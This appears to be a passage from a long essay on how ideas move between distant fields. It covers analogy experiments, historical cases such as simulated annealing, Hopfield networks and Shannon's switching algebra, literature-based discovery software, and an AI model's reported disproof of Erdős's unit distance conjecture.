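If retrieval is the main obstacle, a device that only points to the right source could provide much of the benefit of broad knowledge. In Gick and Holyoak's experiments, memorising the fortress story along with two others raised the success rate from 8% to 20%, and the hint raised it to 92%, so about six-sevenths of the improvement came with the hint. This estimate is rough because it compares small groups from separate experiments, but the difference is large.

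The hint worked partly because there were only three stories to consider. Trench, Rivas and colleagues found in *Spontaneous and Voluntary Analogical Retrieval During Problem-Solving and Hypothesis Generation* that telling people to search their memory for analogies while they solved a problem did no better than leaving them to be reminded spontaneously. A useful device would therefore have to narrow the possible sources to a few, as the biologists' gene search did. That search could do so because similar sequences often have similar functions. Designers of analogy search engines have no equally simple code for comparing ideas from different fields.

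The person who receives the suggestion must also understand it. Anyone can follow the story of the general, but a borrowed idea is harder to map and adapt when it takes years of study to understand.

### Tests of language models

Dwarkesh Patel's complaint about language models describes a failure of retrieval, much like that of the students who had memorised the fortress story but didn't use it.

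Most tests have examined mapping instead. Gentner describes a 2023 study by Webb and colleagues in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, did well on a range of analogy problems. In 2024, Lewis and Mitchell found that GPT-3 and GPT-4 did substantially worse than people on similar problems that were not in their training data. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied in *Evidence from Counterfactual Tasks Supports Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, where they found that a model could solve altered problems of this kind if it could also write and run code. This suggests that some earlier failures came from difficulty with steps such as counting through a rearranged alphabet rather than from an inability to map relations. But the problems used strings of letters and supplied the source, so success doesn't show that a model could find a useful idea in a distant field.

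Tests that use stories are closer to the human experiments. In *ARN* (2024), Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues asked models to recognise which stories were analogous. GPT-4 could usually do this when the stories also resembled each other on the surface, but without worked examples it scored below chance on far analogies. People in Gentner's experiments had trouble retrieving such stories but could recognise a good match when they saw one, whereas GPT-4 had trouble with recognition itself. GPT-4 is an old model, so its score is a poor guide to what later ones can do.

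OpenAI's geometry result, which drew on number theory, is stronger evidence about retrieval, but a single success doesn't show how often a model fails to make such connections. To measure that, researchers could give a model many unsolved problems whose solutions depend on ideas from other fields that it can explain when asked, and compare its success with and without a hint. The radiation problem would be unsuitable because its solution appears in many psychology textbooks.

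## Historical cases of ideas and methods moving between fields

Dunbar suspected that scientists use many famous analogies between distant fields only to explain discoveries they have already made. Notebooks and original papers provide a test, because scientists wrote them at or near the time of discovery. In four well-known cases, these records show that a concept or formal method moved from one field to another and that the new work depended on it. The cases differ in how much the borrower knew about the source field and how much had to change before the borrowed idea worked.

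### From simulated matter to chip design

In 1953 Nicholas Metropolis and four colleagues published a way to simulate a substance at a fixed temperature on an early computer. The program moves a particle at random and calculates the change in energy, ΔE. If the move lowers the energy, the program keeps it. If the move raises the energy, the program keeps it with probability e^(−ΔE/T), where T is the temperature. A move that raises the energy by 1 has a 37% chance of being kept when T is 1, but less than a 1% chance when T is 0.2.

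Thirty years later, Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi (1983), in *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, used the same rule to lay out computer components and plan routes. They replaced energy with a quantity to be minimized, such as the length of a salesman's tour, and the movement of a particle with a small change to the design. Temperature became a setting for how readily the program accepts a worse design. Metropolis's program had kept the temperature constant, but theirs started it high and lowered it gradually, as a metalworker cools metal slowly to anneal it. Accepting some worse designs early on lets the search escape from a design that is not the best but that no small change would improve. Exact methods could then handle tours of at most a few hundred cities, while the new method found good tours of up to several thousand, though not provably the best.

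The people who made this connection understood both fields well. They worked at IBM and knew the problems of computer design first-hand, and Kirkpatrick had published a model of spin glasses with David Sherrington in 1978. Spin glasses are magnetic materials in which some pairs of atoms tend to line up and others to point in opposite directions, so no arrangement satisfies every pair. Physicists call this conflict frustration, and Kirkpatrick (1984) stressed its importance in difficult design problems.

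### From magnets to memory

The same spin-glass model led to a theory of memory. Knuuttila and Loettgers (2014), in *Magnets, spins, and neurons*, trace its ancestry to a simple model of magnetism that Ernst Ising analysed in the 1920s. Each atom has a spin, S, which is +1 or −1, and a number J gives the strength of the coupling between two spins. The energy of the whole system is:

E = −(sum of J × S × S over all coupled pairs)

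In Ising's model, only neighbouring spins interact. In a magnet, every coupling J is positive, so the energy is lowest when all the spins point the same way, either up or down. Sherrington and Kirkpatrick coupled every spin to every other and mixed positive and negative values of J, which gave their system many low-energy arrangements instead of two.

John Hopfield, a physicist who had moved into biology, wanted to explain how a brain could recover a whole memory from part of it. He first tried the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die by simple rules, but couldn't find rules that made the system settle into a stored pattern. He then turned to spin glasses and treated each low-energy arrangement as a memory.

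Suppose four neurons store the pattern +1, +1, −1, −1. Each J is the product of the two neurons' values in the pattern, so it is +1 for a pair that should agree and −1 for a pair that should differ. If the network starts with an error in the last neuron (+1, +1, −1, +1), that neuron adds up the signals from the other three, each multiplied by its coupling, and gets −1 − 1 − 1 = −3. The total is negative, so the neuron switches to −1, which completes the pattern and lowers the energy from 0 to −6.

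Hopfield had to make several changes for this to work. A magnet's couplings come from the material, but he set his with a rule from the psychologist Donald Hebb, that neurons that are active together strengthen their connection. Physicists studied spin glasses by summing over every possible state. This reveals little about how a system moves towards one of them, so he used a step-by-step updating rule instead. To guarantee that the energy would fall, he also assumed that any two neurons influence each other equally, which is unrealistic.

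Noticing the resemblance between neurons and atoms was easier than putting it to use. B.G. Cragg and H.N.V. Temperley compared interacting neurons with interacting atoms in 1954, 28 years before Hopfield's paper. They couldn't have used the version of the comparison that eventually worked, because physicists did not yet have a model of spin glasses. Hopfield's work earned him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. According to Europhysics News (2025), the prize recognised the use of ideas and tools from physics to found the science of neural networks.

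### From logic to switching circuits

Claude Shannon used symbolic logic to analyze electrical circuits. He had studied logic at the University of Michigan, where he took degrees in mathematics and electrical engineering. He then worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a calculating machine controlled by relays, which are electrically operated switches. Engineers designed relay circuits largely by intuition. In *A Symbolic Analysis of Relay and Switching Circuits* (1938), Shannon showed that these circuits obey the algebra of true and false statements that George Boole had devised in the nineteenth century.

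If current should flow when switches A and B are both closed, or when A and C are both closed, a circuit built directly from that description needs four contacts. Boole's algebra turns "(A and B) or (A and C)" into "A and (B or C)", which needs three. One example in Shannon's paper goes from 13 contacts to six. Shannon hardly changed the algebra. He only had to decide which operation stood for switches in series and which for switches in parallel.

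### From human population to species

Charles Darwin borrowed a concept, but very little mathematics, from the economist Thomas Malthus. Malthus had argued that an unchecked human population doubles every 25 years, while food increases at best by a constant amount over the same period. After a century there would be 16 times as many people but at most five times as much food. Darwin worked through the consequences for animals and plants in his notebook on 28 September 1838. In his autobiography, written almost four decades later, he gave the month as October and added that he had read Malthus for amusement.

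Darwin was already looking for a cause of change in species, and he had met the idea of a struggle in nature before. He wrote in his notebook that even the botanist Augustin de Candolle, who had described plants as at war with one another, did not convey the struggle as strongly as Malthus. The historian Sandra Herbert argued in 1971 that Malthus drew Darwin's attention to competition between members of the same species. Darwin then had to add inherited differences between individuals, so that the survivors would differ from those that died. His conclusion was also far from that of Malthus, who had used the argument to deny that society could improve without limit. Darwin took two decades to publish the full theory.

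### How much the borrowers knew

| Borrower | What moved | Knowledge of the source field | Others who made a similar link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirkpatrick and colleagues | A simulation method | Research expertise | Pincus (1970), Khachaturyan and colleagues (1979), Černý (1985) |
| Hopfield | A model and its concepts | Research expertise | Cragg and Temperley (1954), Little (1974) |
| Shannon | An algebra | University study | Nakashima (1930s), Shestakov (1930s) |
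| Darwin | A concept | Mainly one book | Wallace (1858) |

In each case someone knew the relevant ideas from both fields, as even the weak form of premise 2 requires. But Darwin did not have to become an economist, and Shannon did not have to do research in logic. Kirkpatrick and Hopfield needed deeper knowledge of physics because they had to decide which parts of it to keep.

More than one person made each connection. EncycloSearch, for example, lists several independent introductions of techniques like simulated annealing. Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection when he recalled Malthus's argument during a fever, more than ten years after reading it. This suggests that the necessary combination of knowledge was not limited to one exceptional person. Akira Nakashima, a Japanese engineer, worked out an algebra of relay circuits without knowing Boole's, so a specialist could reach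 the result without the distant field. However, historians search hard for forerunners of famous ideas and might find fewer for obscure ones.

### Templates that travel between fields

The philosopher Paul Humphreys pointed out that the mathematical sciences reuse a fairly small number of equations and methods, which he called computational templates. Newton's law F = ma describes a particular system only once someone specifies the force. Substituting the force of a spring, −kx, gives −kx = ma, which describes a simple oscillation. A scientist can then apply it to a particular spring by measuring k. Humphreys thought the most important templates are ones people can solve.

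Knuuttila and Loettgers accept that this matters but doubt that it explains how models move between fields. Parts of the spin-glass model entered neuroscience while physicists were still arguing over whether their method of solving it produced false results. Knuuttila and Loettgers think a "model template" moved between the fields, meaning a mathematical structure together with a general idea of what it describes. In Ising's model and its descendants, the idea is that many simple parts can produce order by influencing one another, whatever the parts are made of. Hopfield wrote in 1982 that he was looking for properties that would survive changes in the details of his model. Researchers can use the general idea to see where else the mathematics might apply, and they have applied it widely. Their paper *Magnetized Memories* cites a 2001 lecture that Sherrington called "On magnets, microchips,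 memories and markets".

Once somebody has built a template, it can serve as an interface through which people in separate fields exchange results. A delivery company that plans its routes by simulated annealing has to supply a cost function, a list of permitted changes and a cooling schedule, but its planners don't need to know any physics. Much of computing has spread this way. *The rise of methods-driven science* describes how computer science developed general-purpose tools that other disciplines then adopted. Premise 2 is therefore more plausible for building a template than for using one.

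But a user who doesn't know a template's assumptions can easily misapply it. Hopfield's guarantee that the energy falls depends on each pair of neurons influencing each other equally, and this condition isn't apparent from the formula. In the 1970s, enthusiasts applied catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics about sudden changes, to subjects as remote as prison riots. Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann argued in 1977 that many of these applications rested on poor reasoning and little evidence. The mathematics was sound, but judging whether it applied to prison riots required knowledge of prisons.

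### Turing's work within logic

Turing's 1936 paper is a counterexample. Its reference list is conventional, but its argument is stronger evidence. The mathematician David Hilbert had asked for a definite procedure that could decide whether any given statement follows from the rules of formal logic. To show that none exists, Turing first had to define "procedure" exactly. He considered what a person does when calculating on paper, reading a few symbols at a time and following a finite set of rules, and defined an abstract machine that does the same.

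Li and colleagues describe this as a local search, and a radical one because Turing looked for a weakness in his field's accepted ideas instead of extending them. The idea of a machine also reached him through logic, and he needed no engineering to develop it. According to his biographer Andrew Hodges, Turing had attended lectures at Cambridge in which the mathematician Max Newman described Hilbert's question as one about a "mechanical process". The logician Alonzo Church also answered the question in 1936, without any machine. Turing's paper influenced fields far beyond logic, but that doesn't show that its ideas came from distant fields.

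### New instruments as the source of discoveries

Alexander Krauss, a researcher at the Spanish National Research Council, offers a different account of breakthroughs in *Discovery tools* (2026). He examined all 533 discoveries that won a science Nobel Prize between 1901 and 2022, and classed 149 of them, or 28%, as methods or instruments. He also traced the origins of ten tools that had each led to at least four later prize-winning discoveries. Their inventors typically started from a defect in an existing tool. Theodor Svedberg built the ultracentrifuge because he could not learn enough about small particles with the ultramicroscope. His student Arne Tiselius then developed electrophoresis, which separates molecules by their electric charge, to get past the limits of the ultracentrifuge. Both men were chemists improving the tools of their own subject.

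Such tools can also produce discoveries that nobody was looking for. In *Predictable serendipity* (2026), Krauss found that about one in six of more than 750 major discoveries involved reported luck, and that these discoveries tended to follow soon after a new tool. X-rays, for instance, were discovered during work with a discharge tube. A researcher who sees something unexpected through a new instrument has not necessarily combined two bodies of knowledge.

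Krauss also reports that eight of the ten inventors were interdisciplinary, compared with 54% of other prize-winning discoverers. This is weaker evidence for breadth than it looks. Even if the true rate were 54%, about 9% of groups of ten would include eight or more interdisciplinary people. Krauss counts anyone with degrees in different fields as interdisciplinary, regardless of how useful the second field was. Charles Townes, who built the forerunner of the laser, had degrees in physics and modern languages. Kary Mullis, who invented a method for copying DNA, had studied chemistry and biochemistry, which are closely related.

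Krauss's account partly competes with recombination as an explanation and partly includes it. He lists four ways new methods arise: inventing one outright, extending an existing one, combining several, and adopting one from another field. Combining and adopting are forms of recombination, sometimes between distant fields. Economists, for example, took up randomised trials in earnest only in the early 2000s, decades after medical researchers began using them. Tiselius's work shows that extending a method may require only deep knowledge of one field. AcademicJobs' *Nature Study Tools Drive Science Discoveries and Predict Breakthroughs* reports that 47% of Nobel discoveries in a related study by Krauss used tools that other people had made. But a tool made by someone else can come from the same field, so that figure doesn't measure distance either.

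The larger claim, that new methods drive discovery, also needs a comparison with ordinary research, because a tool can be necessary for a discovery without explaining why one of its many users made it. *Redefining the scientific method* (2024), also by Krauss, found that scientists had used statistical methods in 62% of major discoveries, but scientists also use statistics in much unremarkable work. *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science* (Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann, 2026), a study of more than 3 million articles, shows that methods have become more prominent throughout science.

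Building a tool can take more knowledge than using it, as with Kinect. Krauss notes that AlphaFold took extensive collaboration between disciplines, but a biologist can use its predictions without knowing how to train a neural network.

### What case histories leave out

People retell the stories of Shannon and Darwin because the connections are surprising, so a collection of such stories can't show how often distant transfer succeeds. Suppose scientists try 1,000 times to borrow from a distant field and 10,000 times to solve problems with their own field's methods, and 1% of each succeed. There would be ten successful transfers and 100 successes from within. A book about only the ten transfers would make borrowing seem especially effective, even though both approaches succeeded at the same rate.

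Failed transfers also leave few records. Hopfield's attempt with the Game of Life is on record because he told Knuuttila and Loettgers about it. His next attempt had succeeded, which gave them a reason to ask. Catastrophe theory is an exception, since it was famous before critics attacked it. Krauss concedes a similar gap in his own evidence, which includes only methods that reached publication.

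People judge the distance between fields unreliably once the connection is familiar. Logic and circuit design now seem close because computer science students learn them together. Distance can also be overestimated. Darwin's borrowing from Malthus was less remote than the phrase "from economics to biology" suggests, because Malthus's essay already contained some of the biology. Later editions, including the one Darwin read, open with Benjamin Franklin's remark that only crowding limits the increase of plants and animals.

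## Software that links separate literatures

Darwin came across Malthus's argument because he was reading for amusement. Many other useful pairs of texts may never reach the same reader. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, called the unnoticed connections between such texts "undiscovered public knowledge". If one group of papers shows that A affects B, and another shows that B affects C, then A may affect C. Both findings are in print, but someone who reads only one group won't see the connection.

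### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In Raynaud's syndrome, cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes close up. Swanson started from the medical literature on the condition. According to *EpiphaNet*, a few reports described patients' blood as unusually thick and their red cells as unusually stiff, so he looked for papers about these properties that didn't mention Raynaud's. Some reported that fish oil makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible, which suggested that fish oil (A) might help people with Raynaud's (C) through its effect on the blood (B).

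Swanson (1987), in *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, compared 25 articles on fish oil's effects on blood with 34 on how similar changes might help Raynaud's patients. The two groups almost never cited each other. He had found the link by trial and error and wondered whether a systematic search could find others.

Such a chain justifies a test but doesn't prove anything. The effect of A on B may be too small to matter, or A may also do harm by another route. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) describe a possible case of harm in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*. Evidence already suggested that the drug indomethacin might protect against Alzheimer's disease, but they found an overlooked connection suggesting that it could make patients' thinking worse.

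Doctors at Albany Medical College tested fish oil on 32 Raynaud's patients, giving some of them olive oil as a placebo. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports that after six weeks on fish oil, the median time before cold brought on an attack had risen from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes. The benefit appeared only in primary Raynaud's, the form not caused by another disease. At a later visit, the doctors could no longer provoke an attack in five of the 11 patients with this form who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil.

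Swanson cited the trial as support for his method in a letter to a journal, *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989). The trial was small, but it does support his hypothesis. However, the doctors said they tried fish oil because its fatty acids help blood vessels respond to a poor blood supply, so they may have had the idea independently. In that case, Swanson's method found a link that doctors were about to find anyway.

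Swanson's second example, from 1988, was a possible link between magnesium deficiency and migraine, based on eleven indirect connections. For instance, some papers showed that magnesium can inhibit spreading depression, a wave of disturbed activity in the brain, and others suggested that spreading depression plays a part in migraine. Swanson and Smalheiser reported in 1996 that more than 12 research groups had since found either low magnesium in migraine patients or some benefit from supplements. The link was worth investigating, but the controlled trials are less convincing. *Magnesium in the prophylaxis of migraine* (1996) describes a trial that stopped early because ten of 35 patients had responded to magnesium and ten of 34 to a placebo. *Magnesium in Migraine Prophylaxis* (2018), a review of five trials, rated the treatment "possibly effective".

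### Shared words and networks of concepts

Swanson and Smalheiser wrote a program called Arrowsmith to do part of this work. A user chooses two topics, and the program lists the title words that papers on one topic share with papers on the other, excluding about 5,000 words too common to be useful. It then shows the matching titles together for the user to read. Given one topic, it can also suggest others that might connect to it. Gordon and Lindsay (1996) replicated the fish oil discovery using word statistics from complete database records instead of titles.

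If a disease shares papers with 200 concepts, and each of those shares papers with 200 more, there are 40,000 possible chains, so later programs rank them. Many treat the literature as a knowledge graph, a network in which concepts are points and reported relationships are lines, and try to predict which missing lines scientists will add. A simple method scores each pair of unconnected concepts by counting the neighbours they share, with less weight for neighbours that have many connections. If each shared neighbour adds 1 divided by its number of lines to the score, a specific property of blood with five lines adds 0.2, while "inflammation" with 1,000 lines adds 0.001. Other programs, such as the one in *Hypotheses generation as supervised link discovery with automated class labeling*, learn from past examples which features of the network tend to precede a new line.

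### Predicting materials from words alone

In 2019 Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory used word embeddings instead of explicit chains. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers, and words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The program learned these lists from about 3.3 million materials science abstracts, without being given any rules of chemistry. It then ranked materials by how similar their lists were to the list for "thermoelectric", a term for materials that turn heat into electricity. A material that had never appeared in a paper on thermoelectrics could still rank highly if authors had described it in terms similar to those used for thermoelectrics.

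The researchers checked the top ten suggestions by calculating each material's power factor, a measure of its electrical performance. Berkeley Lab reports that all ten were slightly above the average for known thermoelectrics, and the top three were above the 95th percentile. The team also trained the program only on abstracts up to about 2000 and looked for its suggestions in later papers, where they appeared four times as often as materials chosen at random. *Science on Steroids* reports that, of the program's top five suggestions based on research from before 2009, one was discovered in 2012 and two more in 2018.

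This materials science program found connections that specialists had not yet published. But the connections were all within that field, so the program is better evidence for automated reading than for joining distant fields. *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning* (2026) points out that such a program also gives each word the same list of numbers in every context. A word that means different things in two fields could therefore mislead it.

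### Tracking who could make the link

Discoveries also depend on who knows what. Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, built a network that includes scientists as well as materials and their properties. Their program starts at a property, picks a random paper that mentions it, and picks a random material or author from that paper. It then moves to another paper with the same material or author, and repeats the process many times. If these random walks often reach a material, people who study the property are likely to encounter it through their own work or a colleague's.

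The program used only papers from before 2001 to list 50 candidates for each of three energy-related properties. Its precision, the share of suggestions that later became published discoveries, was on average about double that of word embeddings. The difference was larger for COVID-19, where 36% to 38% of its suggested treatments had entered clinical trials by the end of 2020, compared with 10% of those from word embeddings. However, a treatment counted as a success if researchers thought it worth a trial, whether or not it worked.

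Tracking scientists explains only part of the improvement. For the energy materials, the random walks still did much better than word embeddings even without authors in the network. Sourati and Evans suspect that vague words in titles and abstracts distort the embeddings, whereas their network leaves such words out.

They also ranked authors by their likelihood of discovering a new thermoelectric or ferroelectric material, and 40% of the top 50 published one within a year. Many links that are about to be made therefore involve people who already work close to both sides.

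### What hidden years can't test

Most of these studies test a program by withholding papers from later years and checking whether the links it suggests appear in them. This guards against hindsight, but it rewards links that people went on to make. A link they missed counts as a failure, even if it is correct and more useful.

Scoring a program by the share of its suggestions that scientists later confirm favours well-studied areas. Sourati and Evans found that discoveries usually came sooner when more scientists had worked on both the material and the property. Suppose one program suggests 50 materials that all have the desired property, but scientists test only ten of them. It scores 20%. A second program suggests 50 popular materials, of which only 15 have the property, and scientists test them all. It scores 30%, with fewer than a third as many good suggestions.

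They therefore also made the program look for what they call "alien" hypotheses, which are plausible but unlikely to occur to scientists. In simplified form, the score is:

score = (1 − |β|) × plausibility + β × distance from current experts

A positive β favours materials that are far from the people who study the property. Suppose material P has a plausibility of 0.9 and a distance of 0.2, while material Q has a plausibility of 0.8 and a distance of 0.9. P scores higher when β is 0 (0.9 to 0.8), but Q scores higher when β is 0.2 (0.82 to 0.76).

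Few of these hypotheses appear in later papers, so Sourati and Evans judged them by physical calculations or, for drugs, by how close the drug and the disease are in networks of interacting proteins. Scores were available for about 45% of the properties. On average, moderately unusual suggestions scored higher than published discoveries, and the best range for β was usually 0.2 to 0.3. At higher values, the suggestions became much less plausible. This is the most direct evidence that software can find good links that people would miss, but it comes from models, not from laboratories or patients.

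### Searching for the same problem in another field

Software that follows chains of shared terms misses analogies such as the one between a fortress and a tumour, because their descriptions share few words. In 2017 Tom Hope and colleagues proposed reducing each product description to a purpose (what problem the product solves) and a mechanism (how it solves it). A program can then look for products with similar purposes but different mechanisms. For example, origami and a folding solar panel share the purpose of packing a large surface into a small space.

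Kang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting Scientific Creativity with an Analogical Search Engine*, applied this idea to 1.7 million papers. Their program learned from about 2,000 labelled abstracts to pick out words that describe a purpose, then searched for papers whose purposes resembled the user's. They tested it on six graduate researchers, each with their own problem. The researchers read about 30 papers from the analogy engine and 15 from an ordinary keyword search, without knowing which were which, and said what ideas each paper gave them.

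| Result of reading a paper | Analogy engine | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| An idea that needed substantial adaptation | 32% | 12% |
| An idea that could be applied directly | 2% | 19% |
| Either kind of idea | 34% | 31% |

The analogy engine led to more adventurous ideas, but hardly more ideas in total. One researcher who wanted to move heat through semiconductors read about the metal fins that cool electronic devices, and thought of building nanometre-scale versions. Papers helped most when they matched the user's problem in general terms but differed in the details.

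The comparison somewhat favours the analogy engine, because members of the research team first removed its obviously irrelevant results, about a quarter of those they checked. Kang and colleagues later built an automatic version with similar accuracy. Nobody tested the ideas, including whether the tiny fins would work. Still, the engine helped in much the same way as the hint in Gick and Holyoak's experiments, by giving people who understood their own problem a short list of possible sources.

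### Newer tools and general language models

Several newer systems use language models to read papers or propose links. *CHIMERA* (Sternlicht and Hope, 2025) extracted 28,164 recombinations from the abstracts of AI papers published between 2019 and 2024. It separated "blends", which combine several concepts into one approach, from "inspirations", in which an idea from one area suggests a solution in another. In one inspiration, robots explore an unfamiliar area as if they were sheepdogs and its edges were the flock. About 54% of inspirations crossed disciplines, but only 10% of blends did. Researchers seem to draw inspiration from distant fields but to combine concepts mostly from within one discipline, although abstracts may present inspirations more neatly than they happened.

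Sternlicht and Hope also trained a model to suggest recombinations. Given a problem from a later paper, such as how to generate videos that tell complex stories, it had to find the source used in that paper. The correct answer's median rank was 194, compared with 1,305 before training, and it appeared in the top ten about 18% of the time. But five researchers who compared suggestions for 100 problems found the system's top suggestion almost as helpful as the correct answer, so a test with one correct answer can underestimate a tool, as a test with hidden years can.

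*Continuous Knowledge Metabolism* (2026) describes a system that generates hypotheses as new papers appear. For 36 of 50 topics, at least one hypothesis matched a later paper, compared with 15 of 50 for a system that processed the literature in one batch. The matching papers appeared about 404 days later on average. This foresight is useful, but other researchers still found the links without the system's help. One successful hypothesis combined four earlier papers, all about machine learning.

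These newer systems rely on broad training. Sternlicht and Hope used GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, to identify fields, describe problems and reorder suggestions. *BioDisco* (2025) generates biomedical hypotheses with a group of agents built mainly on GPT-4.1. *HypER* (2025) uses a smaller language model trained to follow chains of reasoning between papers, though even a small model's language ability can come from broad training. The analogy engine is an intermediate case, with components trained on general text, including Wikipedia, but it only measures similarity and cannot explain whether a mechanism would work. Arrowsmith, the Berkeley program and the random walks of Sourati and Evans need no general model.

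### Who sifts the candidates

The narrow tools show that a link can be found before anyone knows both fields. Swanson was not a physician, as *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* points out. But he could read both sets of papers and follow their arguments. Swanson and Smalheiser said that recognising a meaningful link required "a high level of subject expertise", and they designed Arrowsmith to assist a person rather than replace one.

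That need has limited the tools' influence. In an essay for the OECD, Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues count roughly 25 specific hypotheses from the main research groups, some of which experiments have confirmed. By October 2021 the field had produced 1,928 publications. Most of the research came from computer and information scientists and concerned methods, and biomedical researchers made little use of the tools. Smalheiser and colleagues blame this partly on software that shows too many candidates and explains them poorly, and partly on training that doesn't teach scientists to search for hypotheses systematically.

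They also describe a trade-off that better software may not remove. The further a hypothesis is from current knowledge, the more surprising it is and the less likely it is to be true. If dexamethasone helps COVID-19 patients, for example, a similar steroid probably will too, but a specialist could think of that without software. More distant suggestions need more sifting, and the people best able to judge one literature may know little about the other.

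Smalheiser and colleagues describe one solution, programs that recommend collaborators from complementary fields and explain what they could work on together. Each collaborator then has to judge only the half they know. The other solution is to have a general language model read both literatures and reject the weak candidate links, as the newer systems partly do. This would save a great deal of reading, but it requires the broad knowledge that a narrow tool was supposed to make unnecessary. With either solution, researchers can still test only some of the remaining links, which is the limit in Weitzman's model. The Albany doctors needed 32 patients and 17 weeks to test one link.

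## Cross-field results from general-purpose AI models

A link between fields is much easier to test in mathematics than the link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome was, because a proof is either valid or not and checking it requires no patients. Mathematics has therefore provided the clearest evidence on whether general AI models can connect distant knowledge. The best-documented case is OpenAI's May 2026 disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

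### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart on a line give n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because most points have four neighbours and each pair involves two points.

A grid gives more unit-distance pairs if the unit is longer than the gap between neighbours. On a grid of whole numbers, most points have 12 others at distance 5, four along the same row or column and eight that are 3 steps one way and 4 the other. Shrinking the grid by a factor of five makes these distances 1, so n points give about 6n pairs. A distance of √1105 gives each point 32 others, because 1105 = 5 × 13 × 17 is a sum of two squares in unusually many ways. But the grid has to be large before most points have others that far away, so the number of pairs per point grows slowly.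 With the best choice of distance, Erdős obtained about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant and the term C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better than his grid. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) recall in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that he eventually offered $500 for a proof or disproof. The best upper bound, n^(4/3), dates from 1984 and did not rule out a much better arrangement, but most experts believed him. Mathematicians had also shown that the conjecture holds, in a certain sense, for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane. *Erdős's unit distance problem and rigidity* (2025) still described the grid as conjecturally optimal ten months before the disproof.

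### From a grid to larger number systems

The disproof starts from Erdős's construction. One can treat the grid point (a, b) as the Gaussian integer a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Some ordinary primes can be factored into Gaussian integers, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which lies at distance 1 from zero and corresponds to the step of 3 across and 4 up on the shrunken grid. The prime 13 also has two factors to choose between, so s such primes give 2^s combinations. Erdős obtained more unit distances by using more primes, but each additional prime required a larger grid.

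OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system instead. A number field adds solutions of polynomial equations to the ordinary fractions, and its degree measures the size of the extension. The Gaussian integers belong to a field of degree 2. In a suitable field of degree 2f, one ordinary prime breaks into f pairs of factors, rather than the single pair possible in the Gaussian integers. Choosing one factor from each pair gives 2^f combinations, which is 1,024 when f is 10 and more than a million when f is 20.

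This gain could disappear because many combinations don't correspond to usable numbers in the field, and fields of high degree may spread their points too thinly. The proof limits both losses by using infinite class field towers, which are infinite sequences of ever larger fields in which these losses grow at a limited rate. The points form a pattern in 2f dimensions, and the proof keeps only two of them. In fields of the right type, a number at distance 1 from zero in one such pair of dimensions is at distance 1 in every pair, so projecting the pattern onto the plane preserves the unit distances.

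A made-up example shows why this construction beats a grid. Suppose it gives 1000^f points, each with 2^f partners. Since 2 is about 1000^0.1, each of the n points has about n^0.1 partners, and there are roughly n^1.1 pairs. That exponent stays the same as f grows, while the exponent for Erdős's grid falls towards 1 as the number of points grows.

The model's proof gave no explicit exponent for how the number of unit-distance pairs grows with the number of points. The simplest version in the companion paper by Alon and colleagues gives about 1 + 6 × 10^−38. In *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, Sawin (2026) sharpened each step and raised the exponent to 1.014, so doubling the number of points multiplies the guaranteed number of pairs by about 2.02. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) mentions a later improvement to about 1.0316. The correct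 exponent is still unknown, but any fixed exponent above 1 disproves the conjecture.

OpenAI describes the model as general-purpose, not trained specifically for mathematics or set up to search through proof strategies. The company was testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems and had not targeted this one in particular.

### How new the connection was

Number theory was already present in Erdős's grid, and Alon and colleagues write that using number fields to look for counterexamples was "not altogether new", though OpenAI said it came as a great surprise that these tools mattered for plane geometry. Hendrik Lenstra had used infinite class field towers to construct error-correcting codes, and Litsyn and Tsfasman had used them to pack spheres in many dimensions. Another step in the proof resembles an argument that Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh used for a different purpose.

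Codes and sphere packings involve many dimensions, so it makes sense to look for them in fields of high degree. Using such fields in the plane, which has only two dimensions, was less obvious. Will Sawin explains that experts had little reason to try it. The natural way to generalise Erdős's construction is to take more and more points from one larger field. This gives Erdős's bound again whichever field one chooses, so the calculation gives no reason to expect that a sequence of different fields would help.

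One of the nine mathematicians, Jacob Tsimerman, had already connected the two subjects. At Boris Alexeev's suggestion, he had briefly looked for a counterexample using a varying family of fields of bounded degree. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but considered that approach frightening and likely to fail, and he made no progress. His attempt shows that noticing a link is different from making it work, as does the history of Strickland and Mourou's laser. Tsimerman knew both the number theory and the problem, and he was trying to disprove the conjecture, but this was not enough, at least for a short attempt.

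### What the nine mathematicians credit

The nine contributors to the companion paper each wrote a reflection on the result, and they emphasise different things.

| Mathematician | Main emphasis |
|---|---|
| Noga Alon | Clever use of sophisticated number theory |
| Thomas Bloom | Patience, wide technical knowledge and a serious attempt at disproof |
| Timothy Gowers | Encyclopaedic knowledge, and time to spend on unlikely statements |
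| Daniel Litt | Attention to whole lists of problems, where specialists may have held a wrong belief or lacked the number theory |
| Will Sawin | A change of approach that the obvious generalisation gave no reason to make |
| Arul Shankar | Ingenuity, good intuition and willingness to try long shots |
| Jacob Tsimerman | Stamina in long and confusing constructions |
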